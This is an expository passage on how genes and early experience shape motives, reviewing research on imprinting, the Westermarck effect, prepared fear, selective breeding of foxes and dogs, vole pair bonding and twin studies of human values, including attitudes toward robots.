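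Many biologists doubted that mammals learned their sexual preferences so simply. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, tested this by giving newborn lambs to goat mothers and newborn goats to sheep mothers. Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998) reports 21 lambs and 18 kids. All lived in mixed flocks, so they also met adults and young of their own species every day. Some also grew up with a sibling of their own species.

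*Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (Kendrick, 2002) reports that when the animals matured and could choose between tethered sheep and goats, the males almost always chose to socialise and mate with the foster mother's species. Having a sibling of their own species made no difference. Females also shifted towards the foster species, but chose the two species about equally. Both sexes preferred photographs of faces from the foster species. Males sometimes still mated with their own species, especially when they had no alternative.

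Sheep and goats whose own mothers had raised them in the same mixed flocks chose only their own species, so seeing the other species every day was not enough to change what they wanted. The bond with the mother seems to have determined which animals they learned to find attractive. Fostered kids also played and groomed less than other goats, as sheep do, but they still climbed and called like goats.

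The researchers later moved the fostered animals into flocks of their own species. After three years the males' preferences had hardly changed, according to *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001). Females switched to mating only with their own species within one or two years, though they kept some social interest in the foster species. Castrating males within two days of birth only slightly weakened their preference for the foster species' company. The researchers therefore suspect that sex hormones around or before birth make males more susceptible to the mother's influence.

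It is much less clear whether human parents affect their children's sexual tastes in this way. David Perrett's group at St Andrews found that people tend to choose partners who resemble their parents in age and in hair and eye colour. Early learning could explain this, but inherited tastes or a shared community might explain it equally well. Adoption studies can help rule out inherited tastes, and a Hungarian study in 2004 reported that adopted women's husbands looked like the women's adoptive fathers. But in 2011 Brendan Zietsch and colleagues found little sign of sexual imprinting in a large study of twins and their partners.

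### Growing up together and losing interest

Growing up together can also reduce sexual attraction. McCabe describes experiments in which Japanese quail preferred their first cousins to the birds they had grown up with. Chickens also prefer mates that look slightly different from their early companions, but not if researchers removed their IMM soon after hatching. Birds therefore seem to use memories of their early companions both to recognise suitable mates and to avoid their closest relatives.

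In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. This is now called the Westermarck effect. It could have evolved because children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant. Westermarck thought it worked through familiarity, so it should also affect unrelated children who grow up together. He also thought it explained why nearly all societies forbid incest. Freud, by contrast, believed that people's first sexual desires are for members of their family, and that societies need a taboo to suppress them.

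Unrelated children who grow up like siblings provide a way to test Westermarck's idea. Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective rural communities, once raised children in small groups of about the same age. From birth, the members of a group ate, bathed and slept in a children's house, and they saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined the marriages of 2,769 couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 couples had belonged to the same group, and none of these had been together throughout their first six years. (Shepher's 1971 abstract, as given in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no such marriages at all.)

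Shepher concluded that a kind of negative imprinting is complete by age six. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, points out that the same couples could support a limit of age three, since 12 of the 14 had joined the same group only after that age.

In *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf describes another natural experiment in Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with their son as his future wife. In other arranged marriages, the couple did not meet until the wedding. Wolf compared more than 14,000 marriages. Couples who first met as adults had 25% more children, while couples who grew up together divorced about two and a half times as often. According to an anthropology textbook from Pearson, couples who grew up together were also more likely to have affairs.

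Wives who had been adopted younger had fewer children and more divorces, and the effect was strongest for those adopted before age three. This is better evidence than the overall difference between the two kinds of marriage, because the low status of marrying an adopted sister might have made such marriages unhappy, but that status was low whatever the girl's age at adoption. However, girls adopted younger also spent longer in families that may have treated them badly.

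### Did kibbutz children really feel an aversion?

Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, object that neither Shepher nor Wolf measured desire, and people do not marry everyone who attracts them. Most kibbutz children left for military service, where they met many other possible partners. Earlier researchers had reported that parents and teachers disapproved of sex between members of the same group, although Shepher insisted that nobody had discouraged such couples from marrying. Couples in Taiwan who had grown up together still had more than four children on average, so they cannot have lost all sexual interest in each other.

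Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in a kibbutz children's group. Only two described an aversion to members of their group. More than half reported moderate or strong attraction to at least one member, though only three reported a romantic or sexual relationship (Shor, 2015, *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*). Attraction was less common in closely knit groups. Shor and Simchai think that people in these groups suppressed their feelings because an affair could damage the group and they would have to keep living together if it ended badly.

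These interviews count strongly against a general aversion, but they have weaknesses. The researchers found participants through acquaintances, and many participants were recalling feelings from decades earlier. Critics also suspected that interviewers with a theory to defend might have encouraged the answers they expected. Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell objected that many of the participants had grown up after kibbutz life had become more centred on the family. Shor and Simchai (2012) reply in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* that everyone in the sample had lived full time in the communal system until at least the age of six.

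Most importantly, the interviewers did not compare attraction within the group with attraction to other people. If familiarity reduces desire without creating aversion, someone might feel drawn to one of seven classmates and still find classmates less attractive than strangers.

The marriage figures do not settle this either. Shepher calculated that if people had chosen freely, about 4% of marriages in small groups should have been within the group, but the actual figure was 14 out of 2,769, or 0.5%. When John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985, however, he found that 14 was close to the number expected by chance once he allowed for the other partners available.

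Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim in 2012 and asked how they would feel about sex with particular members of their childhood group. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women showed the opposite pattern. The participants judged sex between a brother and sister much more harshly than sex between members of the same group. Shor thinks this supports a social explanation, because children spent more time with their group than with their siblings. The sample is too small to show whether men and women really differ.

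### Two cues that someone is a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides had already proposed a more detailed version of Westermarck's idea in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). They suggest that the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is. They call this estimate the kinship index, and propose that a higher index increases the wish to help that person and reduces sexual interest in them.

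In their model, the brain uses two main cues. The first is seeing one's mother care for the other person as a newborn. An older child can use this cue to recognise a younger sibling. A younger child was not alive when its older siblings were babies, so it relies on the second cue, which is how long the two live together while their parents are looking after them.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn from scratch which cues indicate kinship. To learn that the babies its mother nurses are usually its siblings, the child would already have to know who its siblings were. Genes must therefore specify the cues, while experience determines which people they apply to. Here again, proxy cues make up for the lack of direct access to a concept.

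The researchers tested the model with surveys of more than 600 people. Participants reported how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusted they were by the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was. Among people who had not seen their sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped more and were more averse to incest. Among people who had seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, both helping and aversion were high, and the time they had lived together did not predict either.

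This pattern is evidence against two separate effects of familiarity. If each cue simply added to affection and disgust, living together for longer should have mattered in both groups. In 128 pairs in which the participant was the older sibling, the correlation between seeing the newborn and helping was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in helping. The correlation for time spent together was 0.24, but it fell almost to zero once the researchers allowed for the newborn cue. The cues also seemed to matter more than people's beliefs about who was related to them. Participants who knew that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling still helped more, and felt more disgust, if they had lived together for longer.

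A more ordinary explanation for the results on helping is that people usually grow fond of those they live with, and parents may ask an older child to help with a new baby. This would explain the aversion to incest less easily, but some of the evidence for that aversion comes from small groups, such as the 30 people in the analysis of moral judgements among older siblings. The researchers also observed families as they were, so some unmeasured difference between families could have produced part of the pattern.

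Later studies support the model better for helping than for sexual aversion. In 2016 Daniel Sznycer and colleagues reported six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina in which both cues predicted how much people helped their siblings. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study from the same year, found that time spent living with an opposite-sex sibling did not predict aversion to incest, but time spent living with a same-sex sibling did. The model predicts the reverse, because only opposite-sex siblings risk having a child together.

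Lieberman and colleagues rejected an early critical period because they found that the total time siblings lived together mattered more than the age at which they began, but Luo's results complicate that conclusion. Luo asked 322 Chinese students, each with one sibling of the opposite sex, to react to a story about incest between a brother and sister. Among 75 men who lacked the newborn cue, those within three years of their sister's age had an average aversion score of 9.85 on a scale from 2 to 14, compared with 7.15 for the others. The difference remained after allowing for the total time the siblings had lived together. Women showed no such effect, and neither did men who had the newborn cue. Luo had predicted this pattern, but the evidence comes from one fairly small group and from reactions to a story about other people.

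Overall, this work suggests that childhood familiarity often reduces sexual interest but does not reliably cause disgust. The effect can fail even among full siblings, and *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* examines why some siblings have sex despite the taboo and any evolved avoidance. The strong disgust many people feel about incest probably depends partly on what their society has taught them.

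### Why monkeys learn to fear snakes but not flowers

Genes can also make some lessons easier to learn than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, while rats that received electric shocks avoided water that came with the light and noise. Both groups had experienced the same signals but learned different things depending on what followed. In 1971 Martin Seligman called this "prepared learning" and suggested that it explains why human phobias so often involve snakes, spiders and heights.

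Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues tested the idea on rhesus monkeys. Wild-born monkeys in their laboratory were terrified of snakes, but monkeys born in the laboratory calmly reached past a snake for food. The fear was therefore not simply present from birth. In 1984 the researchers let six young laboratory-born monkeys watch their wild-born parents react to snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid and were still afraid three months later.

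In an experiment published in 1989, Cook and Mineka edited videos so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Laboratory-born monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. In a similar experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. Since the monkey in the videos behaved the same way each time, the observers must have connected its fear more readily with the toy snake and crocodile than with the flowers and toy rabbit.

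One possible explanation is that genes bias only attention. If snakes attract a monkey's attention more than flowers do, the monkey will more often be looking at the snake when another monkey screams, and it can come to fear snakes through ordinary learning. Research on children gives this view some support. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache found in 2008 that preschool children spot a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. They reported the next year that babies looked longer at films of snakes while hearing a frightened voice than while hearing a happy one. But babies do not generally seem afraid of snakes, and some reach out to touch them.

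Attention alone does not explain the monkey experiments very well. Cook and Mineka reported in 1990 that when videos signaled where to find food, monkeys learned about as quickly from videos of flowers as from videos of snakes. The monkeys therefore noticed flowers well enough to learn about them. This does not completely rule out the attention account, because snakes might hold a monkey's attention especially well when it is already alarmed. In people, the evidence for prepared fear is weaker. Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed conditioning experiments in 2018 and found that most did not show that fears of snakes or spiders last longer than other learned fears.

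Both explanations require some innate means of detecting snakes. In 2013 Quan Van Le and colleagues recorded from cells in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus involved in vision, in two monkeys that had probably never seen a snake. Many cells responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or simple shapes. Such a detector could direct attention to snakes, make fear of them easier to learn, or do both. In each case, most monkeys would learn to fear snakes after seeing other monkeys react fearfully to them a few times, and a monkey that never saw this might remain unafraid.

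### The same experience can lead to different wants

In all these cases, the animal learns from experience about something its genes could not describe in advance, such as a particular hen, sister or kind of snake. Genes have more control over how the animal responds. Early familiarity makes a chick follow its mother, makes a male lamb raised by a goat grow up to court goats, and makes a quail less interested in mating with its nestmates. Familiarity alone does not determine whether an animal will follow, court or avoid what it knows, so inherited circuitry must determine much of this.

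Genes also influence which cues start the learning and when it can happen, though they control the timing more tightly for some kinds of learning than for others. A chick has a few days to imprint, while siblings may affect each other's feelings throughout childhood, and monkeys can learn to fear snakes well after infancy. Genes can thus produce a fairly predictable motive without specifying its object, as long as the young animal grows up in roughly the conditions its ancestors did.

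## Can selective breeding change what an animal wants?

Selective breeding tests more directly whether genes can alter a motive. Breeders choose which animals reproduce based on their behaviour, and raise every generation in the same way. If the behaviour of their descendants changes while that of unselected animals' descendants does not, genetic change is the likely cause. Comparing dogs with wolves gives less clear evidence because, as *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* explains, a domestic animal and its wild relative differ in their surroundings and experiences as well as their genes.

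The breeder's equation predicts how much one generation of selection will change a trait:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the trait's average among the animals chosen as parents minus its average in the population they came from. The heritability, h², here includes only genetic effects that add together and pass reliably from parent to offspring. The response, R, is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

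Suppose German Shepherds average 50 on a test of boldness, and a breeder mates dogs that average 60. The parents' advantage, S, is 10 points. Earlier estimates of the heritability of boldness in this breed reach 0.25, so the expected gain, R, is 2.5 points, and the puppies should average 52.5. The other 7.5 points came from the parents' upbringing, luck on the day of the test, or combinations of genes that separate when dogs breed. Ten generations of equally strong selection would raise the average to 75 if the heritability stayed the same. In guide-dog Labradors, *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* reports heritabilities between 0.07 and 0.20 for various behaviours. At 0.07, one generation of the same selection would raise the average by 0.7 points.

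The equation predicts a change in behaviour without identifying its cause in the brain. Dogs that score higher for boldness, for example, might enjoy play more or be harder to frighten.

### Foxes that seek out people

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Russia. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut first excluded fearful and aggressive animals, then bred from the friendliest, about 10% of each generation according to *Human Social Evolution*. To test tameness, an experimenter regularly offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. In part of the test, the pup ran free with other pups and could approach either the person or another fox. The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that differences in experience would not decide which animals seemed tame.

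By the sixth generation, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters. Trut reported in 1999 that these pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. The researchers bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and have kept both lines for more than 40 generations. Aggressive foxes snarl and lunge when someone approaches their cage. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* argues that the tame line changed too quickly in its first ten generations to have depended on new mutations, so selection must have brought together gene variants that the founders already had.

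A tame mother might also make her pups tame by treating them gently, or by having lower levels of stress hormones during pregnancy. To test this, the researchers gave newborn pups from each line to foster mothers from the other. The pups grew up to resemble their genetic parents, according to *Fear and Foxes*. Trut's group got the same result when it transferred embryos between vixens, which makes conditions in the womb an unlikely explanation too.

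Fostering can itself change behavior, at least in mice. Umemura, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice*, gave normal female pups to mothers from a strain that cares poorly for its young. When these females grew up, they spent less time nursing and licking pups. Cox, So and Rissman (2013), in *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, found that moving male pups to another mother, even one of the same strain, could change how aggressive they became, depending on the strain. The fox experiments therefore show that genes account for the main difference between the lines, but they don't rule out some influence from mothers.

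### The foxes were not wild to begin with

In 2020, Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues traced the founders of Belyaev's fox population to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and had already favoured tameness. They challenged the common popular account that the experiment domesticated a wild animal within a few decades. Some of the Canadian foxes also had white patches, which later accounts treated as an unexpected result of Belyaev's selection.

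This history weakens the claim that selection for tameness alone produces the "domestication syndrome", a set of changes that includes patchy coats, floppy ears and shorter snouts. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared skulls and found that wild foxes differed more from both groups of Russian farm foxes, tame and unselected, than those two groups differed from each other. The samples were small, but they suggest that much of the change in skull shape came before 1959.

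The foxes' farm history does much less to undermine the result on behaviour. The tame, aggressive and unselected foxes all came from farm stock, so their shared history cannot explain why they came to differ. But the speed of the change is less informative about wild animals, because the Canadian farmers may have made gene variants for tameness more common before Belyaev began.

One effect of selection was a delay in the tame pups' first fear of unfamiliar things, which Belyaev, Irina Plyusnina and Trut described in 1985. This fear appears at about six weeks in ordinary farm foxes but at nine weeks or later in the tame line. Tame pups therefore have longer to get used to people before fear makes them keep away. *Being a Dog* reports that they also have much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

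Less fear would explain why a tame fox tolerates being touched, but not so easily why it whines for attention. Selection may also have made human attention more rewarding, or removed a fear that was hiding a general interest in company. The tame foxes also gained at least one ability that nobody had selected for. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that tame fox pups used human gestures to find food about as well as dog puppies did. The simplest explanation is that a relaxed, interested fox pays more attention to people.

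### How much does a dog's breed reveal?

People have bred dogs for many kinds of work, so breeds should provide plenty of evidence about inherited motives. Two large studies seem to disagree about how much breed matters. *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour* (MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues, 2019) used owners' descriptions of more than 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds, along with genetic data from other dogs of the same breeds. Across 14 traits, an average of 51% of the variation was associated with genetic similarity among breeds. The figure was 73% for trainability and 62% for chasing. These estimates averaged about five times those from studies within breeds.

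*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them mixed-breed, and found that breed explained only about 9% of the variation in behaviour among individual purebred dogs. A golden retriever had a 40% chance of being in the most sociable quarter of all dogs, compared with 22% for a mixed-breed dog. No behaviour was exclusive to one breed.

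Both results can be right because they measure different things. Suppose breed explains 9% of the variation in a behaviour, and the other 91% is among dogs of the same breed. All of that 9% could still be genetic, and closely related breeds could have very similar averages. MacLean and colleagues estimated how closely behaviour follows relatedness between breeds, using the breed's average genes for each dog. Their 51% therefore does not mean that breed predicts half of the variation among individual dogs.

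The 91 units of variation within breeds can also be partly genetic. Morrill and colleagues estimated that genetic differences account for more than a quarter of the variation in most behaviours, and about half of the variation in retrieving. *Natural Born Detourers* notes that many readers nevertheless took Morrill's study as proof that breeds have few or no inherited differences in behaviour.

Owners' expectations are a problem for both studies, since someone who believes Labradors are friendly may describe a Labrador as friendly. To reduce this bias, Morrill and colleagues studied dogs that had less than 45% of their ancestry from any one breed. People shown photographs and videos of such dogs identified only about a fifth of their ancestry, so stereotypes should have had little influence. Dogs with more border collie ancestry were more responsive to commands, which fits the stereotype.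 Owners of purebred Labradors described their dogs as unusually sociable with people, but Labrador ancestry had no clear effect on this trait in the mixed-breed dogs.

Researchers still disagree about when selection acted. MacLean and colleagues conclude that breeds differ in behaviour more than chance would produce, which implies selection. Morrill and colleagues found that genetic regions associated with appearance differ unusually strongly between breeds, whereas regions associated with behaviour do not. They think most behavioural differences are older than modern breeds, which go back less than 160 years. But their test could easily miss selection that acted weakly on many genes, so it does not rule out more recent breeding for behaviour.

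### Herders, puppies and German Shepherds

Herding dogs are useful for studying inherited differences because farmers still choose them for how they work. Emily Dutrow, Elaine Ostrander and colleagues compared the genomes of more than 4,000 dogs and wild relatives in *Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification* (2022) and identified ten major lineages. Most of the genetic differences between the lineages were in DNA that doesn't encode proteins but can affect when and where genes are active. In sheepdogs, these differences were concentrated around genes that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets.

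In 2025, Jeong and colleagues linked a variant of one such gene, EPHB1, to chasing and biting in working border collies. An expert quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) wanted tests in larger populations, and Jeong called the evidence for selection “suggestive, not conclusive” in Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything*. Both studies fit the idea that breeding changed the brain's wiring plan, but neither identifies a circuit that makes a dog want to herd.

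Puppies provide better evidence about what dogs do before much training. In 2021 Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old future service dogs that had spent little time alone with people. According to the University of Arizona, genetic differences explained more than 40% of the variation in how well the puppies followed a pointing finger, and a similar share of the variation in their attention to human faces. The puppies followed the pointing finger from the first trial and did not improve with practice.

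In *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) object that the experiment lacked control conditions. Puppies might follow any conspicuous movement near the food, whether or not a person made it. The heritability estimate would still be sound, but it might apply to attention or alertness rather than to an interest in communicating with people.

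*Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021) finds that dog puppies are more attracted to people than wolf puppies are, and better at using human gestures, even though the wolves in the study had spent more time with humans. The two species did about equally well in tests of memory and self-control, so the dogs were not simply cleverer. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* finds that well-socialised puppies of six or seven weeks look back and forth between a person and something they want, but concludes that dogs probably still need close human contact to develop this habit.

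Recent breeding can also divide a single breed. German Shepherds date from the late nineteenth century, and by 1909 some breeders were concentrating on work and others on shows. Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*, studied 373 dogs and found two genetic groups that largely matched this division. In tests scored by trained observers, working dogs were bolder, more interested in strangers, and keener to play and chase toys than show dogs. Aggression did not differ in the same way. The observers' scores avoid much of the bias in owners' reports. However, the dogs were usually well over a year old, and people may raise working dogs differently from show dogs, so genes may not explain the whole difference.

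### Burrows and nests in deer mice

Crossing two closely related species can show which parts of a behaviour depend on different genes. Natural selection, rather than a breeder, has made oldfield mice and deer mice dig differently. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel and, for escaping predators, a second tunnel that stops just below the surface. Deer mice dig a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Both species dig their usual burrows even after generations in laboratory cages with no burrow to copy.

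In 2013 Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra mated the two species and then mated their hybrid offspring with deer mice. The next generation inherited different mixtures of the two species' genes. The researchers linked the length of the entrance tunnel to three regions of the genome and the presence of an escape tunnel to one. Some mice dug an escape tunnel without an especially long entrance tunnel, so the two features could be inherited separately.

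Genes could therefore produce the complete burrow without encoding a plan of it. One variant might make a mouse dig for longer before it is satisfied, and another might make it start digging again from the nest. The experiment did not establish what the mice find rewarding, so differences in movement or energy could also contribute.

Andres Bendesky, Hoekstra and colleagues used the same approach to study parental care in 2017. Oldfield mice usually live in pairs and the fathers do much of the parenting, while deer mice are promiscuous and the fathers do less. Fostering pups with the other species did not noticeably change how they later behaved as parents. The researchers studied hundreds of second-generation hybrids and found 12 genetic regions that affected care. Eight had different effects in males and females, so selection could make fathers more attentive without changing mothers to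 the same degree.

Some genomic regions affected several kinds of parental care, and others affected only one. A region associated with nest-building contained the gene for vasopressin, a hormone that also carries signals between neurons. Deer mice had more vasopressin in the hypothalamus and built poorer nests. Giving mice vasopressin, or activating vasopressin neurons in laboratory mice, reduced nest-building but left other care largely unchanged. These experiments provide stronger evidence than a genetic association alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause. The results also fit the discovery that different cells in the mouse hypothalamus control different parts of parenting.

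### Voles that prefer one partner

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, unlike most mammals. To test for a pair bond, researchers place a vole between its mate and a stranger for several hours and measure how long it huddles with each. Studies from the 1990s onwards found that drugs that block receptors for oxytocin, a hormone closely related to vasopressin, could prevent voles from forming a preference for their mates. Prairie voles also have more of these receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, than promiscuous vole species do. These findings led many to conclude that oxytocin was essential to the bond.

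Vasopressin receptors also seemed to matter. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to add more of them to the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, a promiscuous species. The males then preferred their partners to unfamiliar females, so changing one receptor in one brain region was apparently enough to make a familiar mate more attractive.

The claim about oxytocin needed revision after Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues deleted the oxytocin receptor gene from prairie voles in 2023. The voles still formed pair bonds, and the females could give birth and nurse, although fewer of their pups survived to weaning. The earlier drug findings may still hold for normal adults. Other systems could compensate as a vole develops without the receptor, whereas a drug removes the signal suddenly. The drugs might also have affected other receptors.

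Annaliese Beery's group found in 2025 that the deletion does affect friendships. Normal prairie voles came to prefer a familiar companion of the same sex within about a day, but voles without the receptor took up to a week. They were also less likely to stay with their companions when several voles mixed. Oxytocin seems to help voles form social preferences quickly and selectively, but it doesn't seem to be essential for pair bonding. In every case the vole has to learn which individual to prefer. Its genes affect how readily it becomes attached to a familiar animal, much as a chick's genes affect what it learns to follow.

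### New goals or stronger rewards?

Breeding has most clearly changed the strength of motives that animals already had. In 1993, Theodore Garland and his colleagues began breeding mice for voluntary wheel-running, using four selected lines and four unselected ones. After about 16 generations, the selected mice ran nearly three times as far each day as the unselected mice. All four selected lines changed in the same direction, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Drugs that act on dopamine affect running differently in selected and unselected mice, which suggests that selection altered reward or motivation as well as muscles.

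Fear thresholds respond to selection too. *Holding back the genes* reports that all basenji puppies but only 38% of cocker spaniel puppies were afraid when people handled them. The fox experiment shows that selection can also change the age at which fear begins, which affects how much an animal learns to accept.

*Holding back the genes* describes herding, the dog behaviour that looks most like a goal wolves lack, as a hunting sequence with its final steps inhibited. A collie stares, stalks and chases, but normally does not kill. Breeders could have produced this by making the early steps more rewarding and the later ones harder to trigger. The dog then needs training to take the sheep where the shepherd wants them, so herding does not require an inherited desire to pen sheep.

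These experiments make it very plausible that genes can alter human sociability, fear or parental devotion, because humans share many of the same hormones and brain regions. But we can't use them to estimate how much of the difference between two people is genetic, because Belyaev kept his foxes in similar cages and bred from about a tenth of each generation, whereas people choose their own partners and grow up in very different families and societies.

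Finding the same genes in dogs and people does not solve this problem. *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers*, published in 2025, links behaviour in that breed to genes also associated with human temperament and mental health. But according to the paper, the same kind of variant may have very different effects in the two species because their thinking and experiences differ so much.

Some researchers propose that humans domesticated themselves by punishing or excluding violent group members, which selected for tolerance. Their evidence includes the shrinking of human faces, which also happened in some domestic animals. The fox founders' history weakens that comparison, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different explanation for such physical changes. Humans may still have evolved to be less aggressive,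 but their smaller faces are weak evidence for it.

The breeding experiments also provide little evidence about motives that depend on abstract ideas. A fox can see and smell the hand it approaches, and a mouse can feel the soil it digs. No breeder has tested whether selection could make an animal care about something like honesty, which it could recognise only after learning what other individuals know and intend.

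## What does the heritability of human values show?

Researchers usually study twins to find out whether genes contribute to differences in human motives. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins are, genes probably contribute to differences in that value.

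The standard calculation divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share associated with genetic differences whose effects add together, which is the heritability used in the breeder's equation. C is the share that comes from surroundings that make twins in the same family alike, such as their parents' income. E is the share that comes from whatever makes twins differ, including separate friends, luck and measurement error.

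Identical twins share all of A and C, so the correlation between them, rMZ, equals A + C. Fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so their correlation, rDZ, equals A/2 + C. (MZ and DZ stand for monozygotic and dizygotic, the technical names for identical and fraternal twins.) It follows that:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

### Heritable feelings about robots

Tan, He and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Born to Fear the Machine?* to study attitudes toward robots. Evolution cannot have selected for these attitudes, because none of our ancestors encountered a robot. They surveyed 98 pairs of identical twins and 64 pairs of fraternal twins in Beijing, aged 25 to 35. One scale measured affinity toward robots, such as whether a person would feel relaxed with one at home.

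The correlation in affinity was about 0.50 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins. The formulas give A = 2(0.50 − 0.23) = 0.54, C = 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04 and E = 0.50. A share of variation can't be negative, so the researchers' statistical model estimated C at zero, A at 0.49 and E at 0.51.

The coefficients printed in the paper are higher, at 0.67 and 0.38. They cannot be ordinary twin correlations, because 0.67 would make E 0.33 instead of 0.51. They look like average-measure coefficients, which describe how reliable the average of two scores is. Tan and colleagues do not specify which type they calculated, but their confidence intervals are about as wide as expected for average-measure coefficients. Converting the printed coefficients (ICC) to ordinary twin correlations with r = ICC/(2 − ICC) gives 0.50 and 0.23.

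Heritability was lower for other attitudes, including personal fear of robots (27%) and worry about losing control of AI (28%). All these figures are uncertain. Even for affinity, a model with a shared family environment and no genetic influence did not fit significantly worse than the full model, though it came close (p = 0.054). Identical twins also showed no resemblance in how much they cared about harm or fairness, a surprising result that suggests chance had a large effect in a sample this size.

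If feelings about robots are heritable, genes must affect a trait older than robots that influences how people react to them. Tan and colleagues propose that this trait is threat detection. Fear of robots shared some of its genetic influences with victim sensitivity, a tendency to react strongly to being treated unfairly. But the two were only weakly correlated, at 0.15, and victim sensitivity had no connection with affinity, the most heritable of the attitudes. Affinity may depend more on openness to new experiences. Either way, a person could inherit a general disposition and learn what to think of robots in particular from films, news and conversation.

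### How heritable are values?

Many values are older than attitudes to robots, but twin studies of them produce similar results. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed every published twin study of human values. They sorted the values along two dimensions, one between concern for others and concern for one's own success, and the other between openness to change and respect for tradition and security. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most values and most studies. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared family environment generally mattered less than genes.

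That range leaves out estimates too small or uncertain to reach significance, so it makes values look somewhat more heritable than they are. An earlier meta-analysis of 35 twin studies of social values gives a more representative figure, an average heritability of 31%, according to Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*.

Heritability estimates for a single value can vary widely between studies. In 2008, Julie Schermer and colleagues found that nine of ten values, all except achievement, were heritable, at between 10.8% and 38%. *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) used a different questionnaire, in which people ranked 36 words or phrases for values. All seven values in that study were heritable, at between 36% and 63%, including achievement at 43%.

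The highest figure in the 2011 study was for prosocial values, such as being forgiving. The correlation was 0.68 for identical twins but only 0.06 for fraternal twins, so the simple formulas give an impossible heritability of 124% and a family influence of −56%. Genes that act in combination could explain part of this, but so could chance, with only about 50 fraternal pairs. The ranking method was also fairly unreliable. In a 1992 study of twins raised apart, the heritability of altruism as a work value was only 18%. The evidence from twins that values are heritable is therefore much firmer than the estimates for any particular value.

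Genes influence differences in values by childhood. Knafo and Spinath (2011), in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, questioned 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 34% on the dimension from tradition to openness and 49% on the one from self-interest to concern for others. The shared family environment explained almost none of the variation, even though the children had lived with their parents all their lives.

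Adding data from other relatives can separate influences that studies of twins alone mix together. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used answers from twins, siblings and parents in 1,440 German families. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and order, while social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. Genes contributed about equally to differences between people in each attitude, but parents influenced the two attitudes differently.

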